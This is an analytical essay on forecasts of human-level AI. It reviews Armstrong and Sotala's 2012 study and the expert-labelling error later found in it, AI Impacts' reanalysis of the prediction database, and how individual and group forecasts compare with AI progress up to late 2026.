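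The other explanation was that people always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to make the work seem important but late enough that nobody will hold them to it. Of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) had a time to AI of 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they counted as non-expert. They called the expert figure "weak evidence" of a preference for that range. They were more troubled that the charts for the two groups looked almost identical. A chart of 15 predictions whose dates had already passed also looked similar, so they thought recent experts might be making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

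The range itself is questionable because Armstrong seems to have chosen it after seeing the data. In his August post, he set out to test the popular belief that new technology is always 20 to 30 years away. He found that this range did not quite fit but 15 to 25 years did, and he and Sotala tested the revised range in their paper as if it were the original belief. A range chosen to fit a peak will contain more predictions than one chosen beforehand. The contrast with the Maes-Garreau law is also less sharp than it looks, because one ten-year band contained 34% of the predictions and the other 22%.

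### The mislabelled experts

The comparison between experts and non-experts has a more basic fault. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Grace explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the spreadsheet had eight labels for how a person had arrived at a prediction, including "expert authority". That label was applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matches the paper's numbers of experts and non-experts. Sotala thought that someone must have misread the column, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was a mistake.

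"Expert authority" seems to have meant that an expert gave a date without reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. AI researchers who argued for their date could therefore be classed as non-experts. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, was classed this way, while Brad Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and three others were in both groups because the database had several predictions from each of them. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, so the label is related to expertise, but she thought the result was no longer much evidence about experts.

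Armstrong replied with a new comparison using four groups that AI Impacts had defined. The table gives his percentages. The numbers of people are the smallest that would produce those percentages, and they also reproduce his totals.

| Group | People (inferred) | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 22 | 27% | 23% |
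| Futurists | 15 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 8 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 58 | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought that every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The groups no longer look alike, since AGI researchers were about four times as likely as the "others" to choose that range. But if the inferred numbers are right, the 13% for the "others" is one person out of eight, so the gap could easily be chance. The data are too sparse to show whether experts and non-experts differ.

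### Whether the conclusion follows

Even with correct labels, the paper's figures could not have shown that the two groups were the same. The gap between 34% and 39% is about 5 percentage points, but for groups of 62 and 33, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points either way. Non-experts might therefore have been up to 26 points more likely than experts to choose the popular range, or up to 15 points less likely. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats every prediction as independent although some people appear more than once. A commenter on the August post had raised the problem of small numbers, and Armstrong agreed, saying he had avoided formal statistics because they would give "a spurious feeling of certainty".

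The argument from disagreement is stronger. If one expert says 2020 and another says 2070, at least one of them will be wrong by 25 years or more, whenever AI arrives. With dates scattered over a century, most must be far off, unless the predictors have different kinds of machine in mind. This does not show that all the experts are equally unreliable, but Armstrong and Sotala argued that outsiders have no good way to tell which of them to believe.

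Similar predicted times to AI also don't mean similar accuracy. Suppose AI arrives in 2030. Someone who said in 2010 that it was 20 years away would be right, and someone who said the same in 1970 would be off by 40 years, but the charts show both predictions as 20 years. Matching charts would imply equal accuracy only if both groups had made their predictions at the same times. Armstrong and Sotala accepted part of this, writing that their result did not "preclude the possibility of experts being more accurate". In the talk, Armstrong said the result did not prove that experts lacked deep insights, but that it gave no evidence they had any. That is a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that there was "no indication" experts added any value.

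The comparison with failed predictions is biased towards short times to AI. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so one made in 1990 had to have a time to AI of less than 22 years, and one made in 2000 less than 12. Armstrong said that the failed group had no predictions of more than 50 years because nobody in the database had made any before the 1990s. Early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, so he had no date to plot. This does not account for a prediction made in 1985 for 2020, which also could not have failed by 2012. The bias matters less for the oldest predictions, and most of the failed ones were from before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s.

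Armstrong thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that well-informed modern experts would produce exactly the same pattern of dates as their mistaken predecessors. But 15 failed predictions are too few to show whether the patterns are exactly the same. For example, if 5 of the 15 were in the popular range, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 12% to 62%.

Another objection, raised by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, was that recent experts might be converging on dates before about 2050 and that non-experts were rightly copying them. That would also produce a cluster around 20 or 30 years ahead. Armstrong replied that predictors rarely cited each other and that many of the dates looked like individual guesses. The commenter answered that people can influence each other without citing anyone, as election forecasters do when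 they read each other's blogs, and proposed waiting to see whether experts in the 2020s and 2030s still said 2040. Another participant remembered many non-experts relying on what experts had said. Armstrong did not remember this but said he would bear it in mind.

Legg's forecast shows why waiting would help. He told TIME that he had first made it more than two decades earlier, long before Kruel interviewed him. Someone who keeps to one date for that long will at different times be 30, 20 and 10 years away from it. Whether they seem to be repeating the cliché that AI is 20 years away depends on which year's statement the database includes.

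Readers also asked whether people who had correctly predicted earlier milestones, such as a computer winning at chess, gave different dates for human-level AI. Armstrong said at the conference that surprisingly few experts had broken the problem down in this way. He thought a good record on milestones would make a forecaster somewhat more credible, but the forecaster would still have to explain how the separate abilities would combine into general intelligence. He had not compared AI with other technologies either, because he had no similar database for them.

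Another complaint was that people who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it, and so are more likely to end up in such a database. A commenter on the August post therefore wanted to separate people who had volunteered a date from those who had been asked for one. Kruel's respondents mostly belong in the second group, although they chose whether to reply. Armstrong's rules made this separation harder, because a survey of dozens of researchers counted as one prediction, just as a single enthusiast's article did.

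### The 2014 paper on famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh repeated the claim about experts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), two years before Grace found the error. They added that, excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for expert predictions and 27 for non-expert predictions. Similar spread is weak evidence of similar skill, since two groups can be equally scattered around quite different dates. In a footnote, they accepted that experts who publish predictions may differ from the rest of their field, and cited one piece of evidence, from 1973.

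Most of the paper is about five well-known predictions or arguments. The earliest is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference. Its organisers, including Marvin Minsky, thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues judged the proposal well reasoned and the work of the best experts available, but very wrong. They contrasted the organisers with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field in 1965 and was right that its optimism would fade and that the programs of the time would fail to handle ambiguous language.

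Armstrong and colleagues found that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions had done surprisingly well when volunteers checked them, but that he had assessed his own record very inaccurately. They thought Steve Omohundro's argument about the drives of AI systems worked better as a warning of what such systems might do than as a statement of what they must do. Even John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether a computer that follows rules can understand anything, yielded some testable criticisms of the AI of its day. The cases are more informative than the charts about why forecasts go wrong, because they examine the reasoning behind each forecast. But Armstrong and colleagues chose these five cases because they were famous, so they cannot show how often experts are wrong.

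## Later checks of the data and the forecasts, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 and 2015, AI Impacts edited the MIRI database and reinterpreted its dates. It cut the 95 timeline predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, statements that did not seem to be about general AI, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries collected in a biased way, and survey summaries that Armstrong had counted as single predictions. It also added a few predictions that the original had missed. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, but the mean rose from 2040 to 2046 because a few very late dates had more weight in the smaller set.

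Armstrong had given each statement one date, but AI Impacts looked for two. The first is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The second is the latest year for which it implies that AI is still less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates, while "AI will not exist by 2050" gives only the second. The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second.

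This method avoids guessing the midpoint of a range, but it can make people look more pessimistic than they are. If someone says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, the first date is 3000, even if they expect AI within decades.

AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between people's ages and their predicted time to AI (r = −0.017). If the Maes-Garreau law held, older people would expect AI sooner, because they have less time left. This result agrees with what Armstrong and Sotala found when they compared predicted dates with life expectancy.

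AI Impacts' result for the oldest predictions fits less well with the 2012 paper, which found that failed predictions looked much like current ones. All six predictions made before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, the median for the whole set. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 64. However, the count omits early sceptics who gave no date, so it covers mainly optimists.

### Why AGI researchers gave earlier dates

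The clearest pattern in the edited data is the difference between groups. The table uses the first of the two dates.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date | Median among Kruel's respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 2062 |
| Futurists | 6 | About 2030 | Not reported |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | Not reported |

The 2012 paper treated experts as one group and found that their dates looked like everyone else's. But the median AGI researcher expected AI 18 years earlier than the median AI researcher in other areas, so the typical "expert" date depends heavily on the sample's mix of the two groups. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap is about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty between the least optimistic.

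Selection bias could produce this gap without either group knowing more. Suppose five equally well-informed researchers expect AI in 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, and the first two take up AGI research because they think AGI is within reach. The median forecast is then 2035 among the AGI researchers and 2060 among the rest. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* put the likely size of the bias between AGI and other AI researchers at up to two decades. This upper limit equals the whole observed gap, to which other causes probably also contribute.

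Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered two of those other causes. AGI researchers might underestimate how long their own project will take, as people commonly do, or they might be close enough to the work to see something others have not yet noticed. She tried to distinguish the explanations by the shape of the curves. Overoptimism about one's own project might shorten every predicted time to AI by the same fraction, selection would make the AGI group look like the early part of the wider field, and expertise might produce a narrower band of dates. All three explanations roughly fitted the data. The difference matters because expertise would be a reason to trust AGI researchers' dates, while the other two would be reasons to adjust them.

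Kruel's interviews overlap with the data in the table, so they can't separately confirm the gap. His AGI researchers predicted dates 31 years earlier than his other AI researchers did, but his emails may account for as many as 23 of the 29 predictions in the table's first two rows, going by how AI Impacts classed his respondents. AI Impacts' comparison of surveys with voluntary public statements is also circular, because it counted Kruel's interviews on both sides. It found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, as one would expect if people with surprising views are keener to announce them.

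Kruel's changes to the wording of his question may explain part of the 31-year gap in his interviews. Several AGI researchers, including Wang, Orseau and Loosemore, answered the version that named four skills. Rohrer, Finin and Loveland, who work in other areas of AI, answered the older and broader "human-level" version. Legg also answered the older version but still gave an early date, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

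### How much of Kruel's definition AI has met

The median answers in Kruel's interviews were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2035. Linear interpolation between them gives about 14% by 2026. Whether human-level AI has arrived depends on which of the four skills is considered.

AI has met the standard in mathematics. In September 2026 it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Very few human mathematicians have solved even one problem of that importance. The writer Benjamin Todd described both results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

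Programming also qualifies on an ordinary reading of "roughly as good as humans". In May 2026 METR, a group that tests AI models, reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gave mid-2028 as the median date by which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That is a harder test, because a programmer can be as good as most colleagues without being able to replace all of them.

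The remaining disagreement is about science, especially whether AI can run a research programme without help. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) wanted to see an AI propose a new way of training models and verify that it worked on a large model. The researcher expected such milestones to come more slowly because each experiment takes so long.

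The AI Futures Project's milestone for research is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather depend on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that this would probably happen in 2027. Kruel's question set a much lower bar, AI roughly as good as humans. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the latest evidence, AI in a typical run had by September 2026 become as good as a median researcher at judging which research to pursue. This is a model's output and not a test result, but it shows that whether AI has met Kruel's bar is now a close question.

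None of these measures covers engineering outside software. On balance, AI has two of Kruel's four skills as of December 2026, and the other two are unsettled. If AI already has all four, the median respondent, who gave this about a one-in-seven chance, was too cautious.

### Individual forecasts

Loosemore gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2025, but it had not arrived by the end of that year. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, was then 40%, and in April 2026 METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks was still only an hour and a half. Loosemore was right that AI would make rapid progress, but his forecast was the least accurate of the complete answers among the twelve in the earlier table.

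Legg's 50% date, 2028, is still in the future. A straight line between his first two answers gives a 42% chance of human-level AI by 2026, so on his figures its absence today would be slightly more likely than not. Recent forecasts for related milestones fall near his date. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a more demanding condition than Kruel's.

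In his December 2011 post, Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language abilities, nearly all of them learnt, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. When the eight years were up, a reader of his interview asked how close anyone had come. Another replied that rudimentary learnt versions of each ability existed, but that nobody seemed to have tried to combine them. Readers later suggested Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play games, describe images, hold a conversation and control a robot arm. Gato did not process sound, as Legg's description required, and it came about three years late. Still, Legg was right about the direction of progress at a time when most of Kruel's respondents were discussing far-off machines or rejecting the question.

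Anderson's 90% date for a program that understood language as well as a 14-year-old was 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, and there is still philosophical dispute over whether it or its successors truly understand language. Anderson said such a program would be useful for tasks including translation, voice input and finding information in text, and she thought it would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Judged by those uses, it arrived around her 90% date or a little after. She was also right that language would come before science. Dyer had expected the reverse, because he thought technical subjects were much easier for computers than understanding what people say. Anderson's 50% date for all four of Kruel's skills is 2026.

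The time limit on Tromp's forecast runs to about 2052, but his reasoning already looks wrong. He believed that computers would be proficient only at "well-defined and specialized tasks" during his lifetime. The models that now write mathematical proofs, arguably a well-defined task, also write software and converse about almost anything, so they are not specialised. Tromp had seemed a good judge of computers in his own field. In late 2010 he won a long-standing $1,000 bet by beating a program at the board game Go, and around the time of the interview he lost a match to a stronger program. A reader thought this should count somewhat in favour of his forecasts.

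A single outcome can favor one forecaster over another, but it cannot prove any of these probabilities wrong, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Loosemore gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would not exist by the end of 2025, and the median respondent gave 90%. Its absence was therefore nine times as likely under the median respondent's forecast, which is a strong reason to prefer that forecast. The passing of Legg's 10% date in 2018 is much weaker evidence, because he gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by then.

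Testing whether someone's 10% forecasts come true a tenth of the time requires many forecasts of different events. Having full answers from twenty people does not help much, because all of Kruel's respondents forecast the same event, which will have only one date.

### Forecasting records since 2024

Shorter-term forecasts give forecasters feedback that Kruel's respondents lacked. Todd compared 18 months of such forecasts with events in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thought it would have worked well to take what these leaders promised in six months and expect it in six to eighteen.

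Some of the misses were large:

- Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. AI scored 53% a year before that deadline.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was already $100 billion in July.

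Todd traced his early errors to two causes. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also missed that, at the low end of a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and said his forecasts then improved.

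This record is useful, but its results are not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. Forecasters were also not too cautious about everything. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

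The good forecasting record of company leaders also bears on Grace's puzzle about AGI researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gave the expertise explanation, arguing that such insiders should not be dismissed because they know most about the next generation of systems. But when progress beats almost every expectation, the most optimistic people will score best whether or not they know more. It would take a period of disappointing progress to separate the effect of expertise from that of an optimistic temperament.

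The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts faster than most. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, but now all of them thought one was likely in 2027.

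So far this is a surprise about the current pace of research, and the new date could still be wrong. The date depends heavily on METR's estimate of the speed-up, and METR would not have been surprised by any value between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they could not say with confidence why their model had failed.

Larger groups of experts still give much later dates. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues noted in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that this was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. How the question is asked matters as much here as it did in Kruel's interviews. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that different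 framings produced substantially different results, and that surveys may over-represent researchers optimistic about their field.

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not happen before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. Superforecasters gave 2047 as their median year.

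This date is 15 years later than the one Kruel's respondents gave more than a decade earlier, but the panel used a different definition of AGI. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The survey also came before the autumn's mathematical results. Its short-term forecasts had begun to look too low while the panel was still answering. The median expert expected METR's 80% figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May.

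In the MIRI database, by contrast, the seven AI researchers who made predictions before 2000 gave a median date of 1988 for human-level AI, which was decades too early. Recent forecasters have mostly predicted benchmark results months or a few years too late. Both errors can easily occur together, since a model may reach a high score years sooner than expected and still be unable to do everything a scientist does.

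### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasts about unsolved mathematics are the main exception to this pattern of small errors. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports an AI Impacts survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, their median estimate in December 2024 was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium problems until about 2054. AI solved one 28 years sooner. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance of this happening by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

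In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, as their example of an unpredictable insight. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026.

In 2012, it was reasonable for them to infer from the problem's age that a solution was probably not close. On the simple assumption that 2012 was a random moment in the time the problem would stay open, a problem already open for 153 years had a 14/(153 + 14) chance, or about 8%, of being solved within the next 14. By that standard, the proof was surprising but not extraordinary. Nearly all forecasters failed to foresee such results, which supports the claim that people predict insights badly.

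The distinction between insight and sustained work has held up less well. Todd drew much the same distinction. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and he gave this as one reason his forecast was so far off. AI produced new results on hundreds of open problems within months, so the supply of new ideas now seems to depend partly on how much computing time people use to look for them. Armstrong and Sotala could fairly reply that a forecaster in 2012 would still have had to foresee the insights that made such AI possible.
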